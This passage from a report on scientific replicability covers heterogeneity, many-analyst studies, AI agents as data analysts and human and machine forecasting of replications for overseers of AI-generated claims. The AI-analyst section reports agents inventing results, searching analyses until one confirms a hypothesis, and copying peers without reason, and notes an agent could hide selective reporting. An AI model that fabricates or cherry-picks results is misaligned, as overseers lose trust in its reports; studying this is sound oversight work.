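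Whether a τ of 0.10 matters depends on the size of the effect. If the average correlation is 0.40, true effects range from about 0.20 to 0.60 across sites, so the direction is unlikely to change. But the median correlation in SCORE's replications was only 0.10. If τ were also 0.10 for an effect of that size, true effects would range from about −0.10 to 0.30 and would be negative at roughly one site in six.

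### The dispute over hidden moderators

A moderator is a condition that strengthens, weakens or reverses an effect. When a replication fails, the original researchers often suggest that their experiment worked because of a hidden moderator, one that nobody wrote down and that the replicators' setting lacked. This explanation is reasonable, but researchers could use it to defend any claim against any failed replication, so it needs its own test.

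In *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility*, Van Bavel and colleagues (2016) had raters score the topics of the 100 psychology studies in the 2015 replication project for how much the results were likely to depend on time, place and culture. The raters did not know which studies had replicated. Studies on more context-sensitive topics replicated less often (correlation −0.23), and the relationship held after adjustment for features such as the original effect size.

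Inbar (2016) replied that the association might be spurious, because social psychology has more context-sensitive topics than cognitive psychology and its studies also replicated less often. When he controlled for subfield, the ratings no longer predicted replication. Van Bavel and colleagues answered that sensitivity to context could be why social psychology replicates less. Both readings fit the data. The two subfields also differ in their typical designs and effect sizes, and a correlation across 100 studies can't separate the influence of these differences from that of context.

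The many-labs projects provide a better test for hidden moderators. If an effect depends on some local condition, it should appear at the sites that have the condition and vanish at those that lack it, which would produce a large τ. *Many Labs 2* mostly did not find this pattern. For the effects that were null overall, more than 90% of the individual samples typically showed no effect either, and only one of these effects varied significantly between samples. Defenders of the original findings for these effects would therefore have to name a condition that was missing at nearly every site.

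One candidate is the protocol, which all the sites shared. Ebersole and colleagues tested this in *Many Labs 5* (2020), using ten studies from the 2015 project whose original authors had objected to the replication plan in advance. Only one of the ten had replicated. The team revised the protocols, put them through formal expert review, and ran the old and new versions side by side in three to nine laboratories per study. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Expert revision made almost no difference, at least for these ten, so the authors' objections were not good evidence that the first replications had been unfair tests.

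Culture is another candidate. Klein and colleagues divided their samples by whether the country scored above or below average for being Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Of the 14 effects that clearly replicated, all but the north-and-wealth effect were of similar size in both groups. The comparison was exploratory and rather crude, since it sorted countries into only two groups.

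Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argue that other researchers have read too much into the project's results. They say the samples differed little culturally and the project had little statistical power to detect cultural differences. However, when they reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, the conclusion did not change much. The data therefore contain no sign of large cultural differences in these effects, but they cannot rule out such differences for other effects or for populations the project did not reach. Results also differ by topic. The social class replications, for example, succeeded more often in the United States than in India.

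For experiments like those in these projects, "it would have worked in the right setting" now seems a weak defence unless its proponents can name the setting and show the effect there. That conclusion does not extend very far, because the organisers of the first project chose short, simple tests that suited a web browser, and neither project drew its effects at random. A drug, a teaching method or a cell culture may depend on local conditions in ways that a questionnaire does not.

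### Changing the design matters more than changing the people

Many-labs projects hold the procedure fixed to isolate differences between populations, so they cannot show what the original researchers would have found if they had tested the same idea with a different experiment. *Competition and moral behavior* examined this question by combining 45 experimental designs, contributed by different research teams, that all tested whether competition affects moral behaviour. The organisers assigned participants to the designs at random, so differences between populations could not explain any variation in the results.

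They measured the variation with Cochran's Q, which compares the observed scatter with the scatter expected from sampling error. With 45 designs and no real differences between them, Q should be about 44. It was 181 with each team's own analysis and 162 when the organisers analysed every design in the same way. By the usual formula, (Q − 44)/Q, about three-quarters of the variation in the results reflected real differences between designs. Almost all of that variation remained in the standardised analysis, so it came from the experiments themselves.

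Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared on a common scale how much effect sizes vary across populations, study designs and analyses. They collected 70 multi-laboratory replications, 11 sets of studies that tested one hypothesis with different designs, and 5 many-analyst studies. Variation between populations was relatively small. Variation between designs, and between analyses of the same data, was at least as large as the sampling uncertainty in a typical study. They advise caution about the exact figures, because only a few studies have varied the design or the analysis in this way.

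Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua object in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that any estimate of population differences depends on which populations the researchers sampled. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues saw the same weakness in *Many Labs 2*. The objection seems fair and makes the finding about populations less secure, but it doesn't reduce the variation between designs.

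Variation between designs can matter a lot for a published result. Suppose a study reports an effect 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.05. The standard error covers only chance differences in who took part. If results also vary by an equal amount between reasonable designs, the uncertainty about the average effect across designs is √2 times as large. The effect is then 1.39 of these wider errors from zero, which gives p = 0.17. The original result may still be correct for that one experiment, but it is much weaker evidence for the general hypothesis, which is usually the claim made in a paper's abstract.

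### One dataset, many analysts

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds. The question did not specify, for instance, whether to adjust for a player's position or league, so each team had to decide.

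Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did the same with brain scans. Seventy teams analysed one set of images to test nine hypotheses about which brain regions respond when people gamble. No two teams processed the images in the same way. A clear majority of teams agreed on four of the hypotheses, but on each of the other five, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result. Someone who read only one team's paper on one of those five could not have known that a large minority, or the majority, of teams disagreed.

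The immigration study by Breznau and colleagues (2022) is more troubling because the estimates differed even in the direction of the effect. Its organisers asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The organisers coded every analytical decision they could identify, and these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in results. If that is typical of complex survey data, an overseer will not be able to tell which way an analysis is biased by reading its methods section carefully.

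These cases could be unrepresentative, since an organiser who wants to demonstrate disagreement will pick a question that invites it. SCORE's robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026), was designed to avoid this problem. It took 100 published studies from a stratified random sample and selected one claim from each. At least five analysts received each claim with the original data and paper, and each reported the single result they thought best. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

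About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The numerical results agreed less well, with only 34% of the estimates falling within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d and 57% within 0.20, a wide margin given that the median original effect was 0.43. A change of analyst is therefore fairly unlikely to reverse the direction of a published claim but likely to change its estimated size.

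For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion, and for 80, more than half did. If each analyst had a 74% chance of agreeing, whatever the claim, five out of five would have agreed only about 22% of the time. The higher observed rate suggests that some claims hold up under almost any sensible analysis while others are fragile, so it is worth finding out which kind one has. However, the 34% is not the share of claims that are robust, because unanimity becomes less likely with every analyst added.

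Aczel and colleagues found few ways to predict which claims were fragile. Analysts who gave their own statistical skills high ratings departed from the original result as often as the others did. Claims based on large samples were no less fragile, which makes sense, because more data reduce sampling error but do not show which variables to adjust for. The type of study did matter. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments were unanimous, compared with less than a third of those from observational data, where the analyst has more to decide.

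The reanalyses, which used the original data, also gave smaller effects, with a median of 0.35, about a fifth below the original 0.43. In SCORE's replications, most of which used newly collected data, the median correlation was less than half the original. The comparison is rough because the two projects covered different sets of papers, but it suggests that flexible analysis explains some of the exaggeration in published results and that much of the rest appears only when someone collects or finds other data.

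The study may understate the problem, because the analysts had read the original paper, which may have anchored them, and because the organisers dropped studies whose data they could not get or whose original result they could not reproduce. It may also overstate the problem, because some analysts may have wanted to find something new and some may have made mistakes. However, peer evaluators checked a subset of the analyses, and poor quality did not seem to explain the disagreement.

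Holzmeister and colleagues estimate that variation between analyses is also as large as sampling error. If they are right, design and analysis each add as much uncertainty as sampling does, so the total is √3 times the reported standard error, and the earlier result with p = 0.05 becomes one with p = 0.26.

### AI agents as the analysts

Human many-analyst studies take months or years to organise, so researchers have run only a few. AI agents make them easier to run. Bertran and colleagues gave three datasets, including the football records, to agents built on four language models, and collected 4,946 complete analyses. They specified the exact quantity each agent had to estimate in advance, so that the results would be comparable. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for serious faults, such as invented results.

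The analyses that passed still disagreed. On a question about television news and political views, valid estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many other variables they adjusted for, how they pooled survey years and how they calculated standard errors. Human teams differ in much the same ways. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found different conclusions from the same data in a smaller test, where six models wrote code for one task in a single attempt.

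Bertran and colleagues could also change the analyst's motives while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with human volunteers. They told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible, and this made only a modest difference. They told other agents to look for supporting results, in the strongest version by trying analyses until something worked. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most motivated instructions, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to seek confirmation and a little over a fifth of the others, which narrowed the gap in support but did not eliminate it.

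An overseer who receives one finished analysis without the instructions behind it therefore lacks evidence that can matter as much as the data. The paper recommends that researchers publish the exact prompts alongside the code. That would help with honest users, but someone who ran the agent 50 times and kept the best result could still publish a single innocent prompt.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) followed the design of a human study in which 164 finance teams spent the equivalent of 27 years of work testing six hypotheses about market quality. The new study used 150 Claude agents on ten years of trading data for one American share fund. It took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

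Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Neither group had made an error. Share prices rose over the period, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation between agents on this question, and estimates within each group were nearly identical. This is much more hopeful than the immigration study, where the organisers' coded decisions explained almost none of the variation, because when one choice drives the disagreement, an overseer can ask which version of the question she cares about.

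Not all of the six questions were so tidy. For one of them, the most influential choice explained only 14% of the variation.

Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of getting the agents to agree. First, other AI agents reviewed each report, and the agents that wrote the reports revised them. Many changed their methods (42% switched to a different measure), but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Next, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. Within groups that settled on a common measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, apparently because the agents copied what they saw. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, and they gave no analytical reasons for switching. So agreement among agents that have read each other's work is poor evidence that they have found the right answer.

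Even independent agents can agree for a bad reason. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 measured trading volume in shares and the others used dollars. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 used shares, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. An overseer who had used only Codex would have seen a precise, apparently robust fall in trading volume. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the year-on-year comparison that 58% of the human teams had chosen, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for an average yearly change. The AI spread is best treated as a minimum. Using models from several companies should widen it, but probably not to the full human range.

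A more direct approach is to list the reasonable choices and run every combination, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the choices for a published paper, a second removes the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the rest and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten non-experimental papers from a management journal, for a median of $56 each. The system reproduced all ten headline results. Across the alternatives, the effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. For two papers, none of the valid alternatives gave a significant result in the published direction, while for the most robust outcome 78% did. In one case the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the paper's own definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another.

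These percentages don't measure how likely the papers are to be right. The ten papers were not one random sample, the count treats near-duplicate analyses as separate, and an AI agent decided which methods were valid, though experts may disagree about that. The list of choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed set of categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit, and at least one decision outside the categories changed the conclusion.

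### What to ask of a context-bound claim

Suppose an AI system reports that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, as Agent A did from one American health survey. The overseer should start with the scope of the claim: which people, when, measured how, and compared with whom. Agent A's evidence comes from Americans in 2017–2018, with depression measured by one questionnaire. If the system instead reports that vitamin D protects against depression, it has extended the claim to other countries, other measures of depression and a causal effect without saying so. The change of population may matter least, because the evidence on study designs suggests that a different way of measuring depression, or an experiment with supplements, could easily alter the answer more.

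She should then ask for the range across settings, given as a prediction interval, and not just the average and its confidence interval. One survey can't provide this range, because τ can't be estimated from a single site, however many people took part. Splitting the sample by region or age would help a little. If no other data exist, it would be honest to report that the variation between settings is unknown, and she would have to use an estimate from similar claims. For an association as small as Agent A's, even slight variation between settings would leave its direction in her own setting uncertain.

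When the data are available, it is now easy to get the range of results across many analyses, so an AI system has little excuse for submitting only one. The overseer can ask for results from agents that are built on different companies' models and cannot see each other's reports, along with the agents' instructions and every completed run. Knowing which analytic choice changes the result most is more useful than knowing what share of the analyses support the claim. Sometimes the options for that choice answer different questions, as with dollars and shares, and the remedy is to restate the claim. Sometimes one option is clearly wrong, and a specialist can rule it out. If neither is true and the sign still depends on the choice, the data do not settle the question, and the overseer should treat the claim as a reason to collect better data, whatever its p-value.

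## How well people forecast replications

An overseer who can't afford to repeat a study, or can't wait for the result, can ask researchers whether they think it would replicate. Economists and psychologists have tested this since 2012 by having people forecast the results of replication projects through simple surveys, betting markets and structured group discussions.

### How a replication market works

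The organisers issue a contract for each study that pays one token if the study replicates, usually by the significance criterion, and nothing if it does not. Traders receive some tokens at the start and exchange their winnings for money at the end. Someone who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating expects to gain by buying the contract below 0.70 tokens, and someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain by selling above 0.40. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. The organisers read the final price as a probability, so 0.62 is a forecast of 62%.

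With only a few dozen traders, there may be no seller at the moment when someone wants to buy. Organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade at a price calculated from a formula. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, write as

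p = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

Here p is the price, s is the number of contracts the program has sold minus the number it has bought back, and b is a constant that determines how far each trade moves the price. They set b to 100. The market opens with s at 0 and therefore a price of 0.50. The price rises with every fraction of a contract sold, and adding up those fractions gives the total cost of the first s contracts:

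cost = b × ln((1 + e^(s/b)) / 2)

Suppose the first trader believes a study has a 70% chance of replicating and spends 10 tokens. She gets 19.1 contracts, and the price moves to 0.55. If the study replicates, she receives 19.1 tokens and gains 9.1. If it fails, she loses her 10. By her own estimate, her expected gain is 0.7 × 9.1 − 0.3 × 10 = 3.4 tokens. The table shows what happens if she keeps buying.

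| Price at which she stops | Contracts bought | Cost (lost if the study fails) | Gain if it replicates | Expected gain, by her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 5.4 |

A trader who thinks a contract is worth 0.70 does best by buying until the price reaches 0.70, because any more contracts would cost her more than she thinks they are worth. The same holds for any other estimate, so a trader who cares only about expected winnings has a reason to move the price to what she really believes. The rule also limits the organisers' loss on an ordinary contract to b × ln 2, or about 69 tokens.

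Real traders will usually stop earlier, because their funds are limited and most people dislike risk. Each trader in this market had 100 tokens, worth $50, to spread over 41 studies, and moving a single price from 0.50 to 0.70 would have used up half the tokens. The final price is therefore a compromise between many small bets, and its accuracy as a probability should be checked against outcomes.

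### Group discussion as an alternative

The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, collects forecasts without trading. It uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes how the protocol worked for groups of four to six people.

Each member first reads the claim, its main statistics and the paper. Working alone, they give the lowest probability of replication they find plausible, then the highest, then a best estimate, and write down their reasons. The organisers ask for the two bounds first to make people think about why the claim might fail and why it might hold up. The members then see each other's estimates and reasons under assumed names and discuss them in a text chat. Each member gives a second set of estimates in private, and the organisers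 combine these into one forecast, using either a plain average or a more elaborate method. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset, which covers 4,000 claims, includes group forecasts calculated by 38 methods.

A trader sees only that a price has fallen and has to guess why, while a member of a discussion group can read that someone has spotted a badly chosen control group. But a mistake stated confidently can spread through a discussion, and the private second round only partly protects against that. The two methods also pay people differently. The experienced participants in the COVID-19 study received $200 for assessing ten claims, whether or not their forecasts were right. This gives them less reason to try hard, but it lets the organisers run the procedure on claims that nobody will ever replicate.

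### How accurate the forecasts have been

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) contains the largest set of forecasts that have been checked against replication results. It pools four projects covering 103 findings, most of them from psychology and experimental economics. Participants, mainly academics, traded in prediction markets on whether each finding would replicate. They could read the original papers and the replication plans, and had up to two weeks to trade, although about 65% of the eventual reduction in error came within the first hour. If a final price of 0.50 or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. The average answers from a survey of the same people before trading were right 66% of the time. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing would have scored around 50%.

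Most of the errors were false positives. Prices were at least 0.50 for 47 of the 50 findings that replicated, but also for 25 of the 53 that did not, so sensitivity was 94% and specificity 53%. If an overseer had accepted every finding priced at 0.50 or more, 35% of those she accepted would have failed to replicate. Low prices were more informative, as only 3 of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated.

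Traders were generally too optimistic. The average price was 0.63, while 49% of the findings replicated. Even so, both the markets and the surveys did better than always forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys* (Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer, 2019) reports scores of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys. The markets' advantage is small, and on the count of right and wrong answers it could easily be due to chance.

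Some of the forecasters' apparent mistakes may have been errors in the replications. Two of the four projects had 90% power to detect the effect as originally reported, but less if the true effect was smaller. Prices were on the right side of 0.50 for 67% of findings in those two projects, and for 80% in the other two, which had considerably more power. We would expect a gap like this if errors in the replications made forecasters look less accurate than they were, though the projects also differed in their fields and traders.

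SCORE was much larger. Two teams forecast the replicability of the same 3,000 social science papers. Replication Markets used paid surveys and prediction markets, and repliCATS used group discussion. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked the forecasts against 37 independent, high-power replications. The median AUC was 0.76 for both teams. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 76% and 78%, but these come from each team's best-performing metric. Picking the best of several metrics after seeing the outcomes makes a method look somewhat better than it is.

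Only 37 outcomes were available to check the 3,000 forecasts, so estimates of the forecasts' accuracy are imprecise. Gordon (2021) explains in *Estimating credibility of science claims* that COVID-19 restrictions prevented the researchers from validating the forecasts as planned. With 37 claims, a measured accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 85%. If roughly half of the 37 replicated, the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.76 runs from about 0.60 to 0.92. Zimmer (2026) reports in The New York Times that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. This similar result is mildly reassuring because it comes from a larger set than the one Mody and colleagues used.

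An AUC of 0.76 may also be closer to the best possible score than it looks. In the worked example with 545 participants per replication, a judge who knew whether each claim was true scored only 0.85.

### Experts, beginners and harder questions

The COVID-19 study tested whether experience helps. Its claims came from 100 preprints (papers released before peer review) about social and behavioural aspects of the pandemic. Other SCORE researchers completed 29 high-power replications. The 98 experienced forecasters were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers. The 88 beginners were undergraduates who had taken, on average, fewer than two courses in statistics or research methods. After discussion, the average beginner was right about 69% of the claims and the average experienced forecaster about 61%. The two groups did not differ detectably in how close their probabilities came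 to the outcomes.

The results don't clearly show that either group could tell which claims would replicate. Forecasts correlated only weakly with outcomes, at 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced forecasters, and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Both groups did better than a coin toss, which the paper describes as some predictive ability, but 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right 66% of the time.

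The experienced forecasters knew research methods but not the particular topics. According to the paper, probably no one is an expert on all of the subjects, which ranged from pandemic humour in Italy to the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexican adults. Still, scores on a quiz about statistics and replication did not predict accuracy, and journal editors recruit many of their peer reviewers from the same population. Beginners gained more from discussion. They changed their estimates by about five percentage points more than experienced forecasters did, and on the replicated claims they tended to move in the right direction.

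*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered famous findings, with a median of about 1,000 citations. The correlation with replication outcomes was 0.43 for final market prices (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for the survey (95% interval −0.12 to 0.58). Both methods were right about 18 of the 28 findings (64%), while predicting success every time would have been right for 57%. The markets' Brier score was 0.22, not much better than the 0.245 from giving every finding the true base rate.

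These results are compatible with the pooled ones because the intervals are wide. The study ran in two rounds, and the correlation for prices was 0.08 in one and 0.56 in the other, a difference of about the size that chance can produce with 12 and 16 findings. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and eight of the forecasts were unusually complicated because success depended on several tests at once. They conclude that forecasts can complement replications but are a poor substitute for them.

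Forecasts have been less accurate when the question was less like a close repetition of a published social science experiment. The COVID-19 paper describes two such cases. In one, experts forecast 22 tests of whether established social theories would hold in a new context, and both surveys and markets were right half the time. In the other, cancer researchers with an average of about 90 publications each forecast replications of five mouse experiments. None of the five replicated, and the experts correctly predicted whether the result would be significant only 30% of the time. Because all five failed, optimistic forecasters would have scored badly, so the 30% figure should not be taken as a general estimate. But an overseer of AI systems in biology has very little evidence that expert forecasts would be as accurate there as they have been in psychology.

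### Do the forecasts beat simpler rules?

*Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a post on Replication Index, a blog about replicability in psychology, argues that prediction markets add little to what anyone could work out without them. It first compares the markets with predicting failure every time. In social psychology, where by the blog's figure about 25% of replications succeed, this would be right 75% of the time, about as often as the markets.

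Betting that every claim will fail to replicate works only for someone who already knows that most claims in the pool will fail. Among the COVID-19 claims, that strategy would have been right 34% of the time. It also can't help anyone choose between claims. Among the 54 social psychology findings in the pooled data, it would have been right 67% of the time, compared with 76% for the markets.

The second comparison, with a simple rule based on the original p-value, is more damaging to the markets. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a larger p-value. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right for 74 of the 103 findings, while the markets were right for 75.

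The original p-value helps predict whether a finding will replicate because findings that needed luck to reach significance tend to have p-values just under 0.05. The table compares the forecasts with rules based on this p-value. For the COVID-19 claims, the rule predicts a successful replication only if p is 0.001 or less.

| | Markets | Surveys | Best single answer for every claim | Rule based on the original p-value |
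|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 pooled findings | 73% | 66% | 51% (failure) | 72% |
| 29 COVID-19 claims | 69% | 72% | 66% (success) | 76% |
| 28 classic findings | 64% | 64% | 57% (success) | – |

(Chandrashekar and colleagues could not easily apply such a rule, because some forecasts covered several tests and some original papers did not report exact p-values.)

The COVID-19 markets give the most direct test of what trading adds, because the Replication Markets team set the opening prices from the original p-values, at 0.8, 0.4 or 0.3. These opening prices were on the right side of 0.50 for 22 of the 29 claims, and the final prices were for 20. There is no sign that trading improved the forecasts, though a difference of two claims is too small to show that it made them worse.

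Traders and a p-value rule can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Replication Index put the market price and the p-value rule into a single statistical model and found that each improved on the other's predictions. Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer compared models using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better. The p-value alone scored 131, the price alone 114 and the two together 105. So traders know something that is not in the p-value, perhaps that a hypothesis is implausible or a design is weak. They also give the p-value too little weight, since otherwise adding it to the price would not have helped.

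Combining traders' forecasts with the strength of the original evidence could make it safer to accept findings. In social psychology, only 16 of the 27 findings that traders expected to replicate did so (59%). The blog Replication Index then kept only those that also had strong original evidence, roughly a p-value below 0.0084, and 14 of the remaining 19 replicated (74%). The numbers are small, and the blog chose the combination after the outcomes were known.

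Traders can also miss published evidence. *Many Labs 2* tried to replicate a finding that asking people about their marriage first changes how they rate their lives as a whole. A 2005 meta-analysis had already estimated a much smaller effect than the original study, yet traders gave the finding a 72% chance of replicating, and it failed. Replication Index concludes that an analysis of all the existing studies, corrected for publication bias, is usually a better guide than a forecast about one of them. That seems right where such studies exist, but a new claim from an AI system will often have none.

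The p-value rule costs nothing, which makes it useful for screening claims in bulk. A survey costs little more and is almost as accurate as a prediction market. Knowing the strength of the original evidence helps even people without training. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology were right 59% of the time from a description of each study, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

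However, the rule worked on papers whose authors were mostly trying to get p-values below 0.05, not 0.005. An AI agent can also get below 0.005 by reporting the best of many analyses, and a human forecaster who sees only the finished report couldn't tell that the other analyses had been run.

### A market needs an outcome

Traders have a reason to be accurate only if somebody runs the replication and pays them. Nobody was ever going to run replications for most of the 3,000 SCORE papers, and an AI scientist system could produce claims much faster than any laboratory could test them.

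Organisers can partly solve this by replicating a random sample. If they test one claim in twenty, they cancel the contracts on the other nineteen and pay 20 tokens instead of one for each winning contract on the tested claim. The expected payment for a contract stays the same, so an honest bet is still the best one. Replication Markets scaled its payments this way for the COVID-19 claims. But under this scheme a good forecast usually earns nothing, so cautious people will put less effort and fewer tokens into trading.

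Random selection also wastes money if the prices already indicate which claims are worth testing. In a decision market, organisers use the prices to choose which studies to replicate. But traders will ignore any study they expect the organisers to leave out, so every study needs some chance of selection, whatever its price.

Holzmeister and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this idea for choosing replications. They took 41 social science experiments that had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had appeared in one leading journal between 2015 and 2018. All 162 traders had a doctorate or were studying for one. They knew in advance that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the 17 in between. A winning contract paid one token if it was on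 one of the 24 studies chosen by price, and 8.5 tokens (17/2) if it was on a randomly chosen study, to make up for that study's 2-in-17 chance of selection.

Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest prices (33%). Both randomly chosen studies failed to replicate. The average prices in the high-priced and low-priced groups were 0.87 and 0.30, close to the actual replication rates, whereas prices in the earlier markets had been too high. The replications averaged 1,018 participants, 3.5 times as many as the originals.

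With 12 studies in each group, the success rate could plausibly be from 52% to 98% in the top group and from 10% to 65% in the bottom group. The design also favours a clear result, because it mostly leaves out the studies that traders found hardest to judge. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.51, no higher than in the earlier markets, even though the team had selected the extremes. The survey before trading did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48.

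The result also depends on the definition of success. Holzmeister and colleagues tried another criterion, under which a replication succeeds if its effect size falls within the range expected from the original study. On that criterion, 6 of the 12 highest-priced studies failed, compared with only 3 of the 12 lowest-priced ones. This is partly because small, imprecise original studies produce wide ranges, which are easier for a replication to fall within. The traders were betting on statistical significance, so this is not a fair test of their skill. But an overseer who cares about the size of an effect should ask forecasters to predict it.

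Holzmeister and colleagues chose to replicate the studies with the highest and lowest decision market prices to get the clearest test of whether prices predict outcomes. A team using a decision market in practice would probably choose differently. The researchers suggest replicating the studies with the lowest prices if the aim is to correct the published record. Studies priced near 0.50 are the better choice for learning as much as possible from each replication. When the claims matter about equally, this second rule seems more useful to an overseer who can afford only a few tests, since she already has a fair idea of how the other studies would turn out.

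Neither rule shortens the wait for a result. Trading closed in November 2021, but the team didn't finish the replications, and so couldn't pay the traders, until October 2023. A decision market also can't cover a claim that nobody could test at a price the overseer would pay, because if the claim has no chance of being settled, no payment, however large, gives traders a reason to be honest. She could still put such a claim to a survey or a discussion group, and some scoring methods work without a known outcome. But every accuracy figure for human forecasters comes from claims that somebody could afford to retest, and nobody knows how well those figures apply to other claims.

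## How well machines forecast replications

Researchers need hours of paid reading to forecast a handful of replications, which is too slow for an overseer with thousands of AI-generated claims to sort. DARPA wanted SCORE to remove this limit on speed. *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence* describes the goal as software that gives each claim a confidence score, explains the score, and is at least as reliable as the best methods that use human experts. SCORE's machines therefore had to at least match its human forecasters, whose median AUC was 0.76.

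### The three systems built for SCORE

*A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype of Synthetic Markets, a Pennsylvania State University system that replaces human traders with small programs. Software extracts 41 features from a paper, such as its p-values, sample size, number of authors, citations, funding and the standing of its journal. These features place the paper at a point in a 41-dimensional space. Each program occupies its own region of that space and buys only one kind of contract, "will replicate" or "will not replicate", when a paper falls close enough to it. Prices follow the same logarithmic rule as in the human markets. During training on papers with known outcomes, the system keeps the profitable programs, adds altered copies of them and deletes the rest.

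The prototype was right about 89% of the papers it scored, but it scored only 68 of 192. If a new paper doesn't resemble any paper in the training set, no program trades and the market gives no forecast.

Cohen explains in *The Reproducibility Crisis in Science* that the MACROSCORE team at the University of Southern California used data from more than 250 million papers to build a knowledge graph, which links papers to their authors and to the work they cite. The team then added details from inside each paper, such as sample and effect sizes. In its early tests, combining the two kinds of information gave better predictions than using either alone.

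The third system, A+, came from the company Two Six Technologies. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes early work by the same team. The software reads a PDF, labels each passage as methods, results and so on, extracts details such as how many participants the researchers excluded and why, and measures how readable and how subjective the writing is. It then links each claim to the study and statistical tests behind it, so that a small sample in one experiment does not count against another experiment in the same paper. The early version correctly forecast the results for 10 of 11 psychology experiments. But those forecasts used only the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size, so they were close to the simple p-value rule that already does about as well as human traders.

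Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that, despite this early promise, the three systems failed to separate replicable from non-replicable claims. The overall distribution of their scores modestly resembled that of the human ratings, which the teams had designed the systems to predict. But a system can give about as many scores of 0.4 and 0.7 as people do and still assign them to the wrong claims. Even a system that predicted every human rating correctly would have repeated the human forecasters' mistakes.

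The Center for Open Science concludes that earlier evidence for machine forecasts deserves some caution. Gelman and colleagues had cited two such results, both with about 70% accuracy. One reason for caution is that a forecaster can do well on papers like those it learned from and badly on others. The Synthetic Markets prototype was trained and tested on papers from the same five replication projects, mostly in psychology, whereas a SCORE claim might come from criminology or public administration.

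### A public competition

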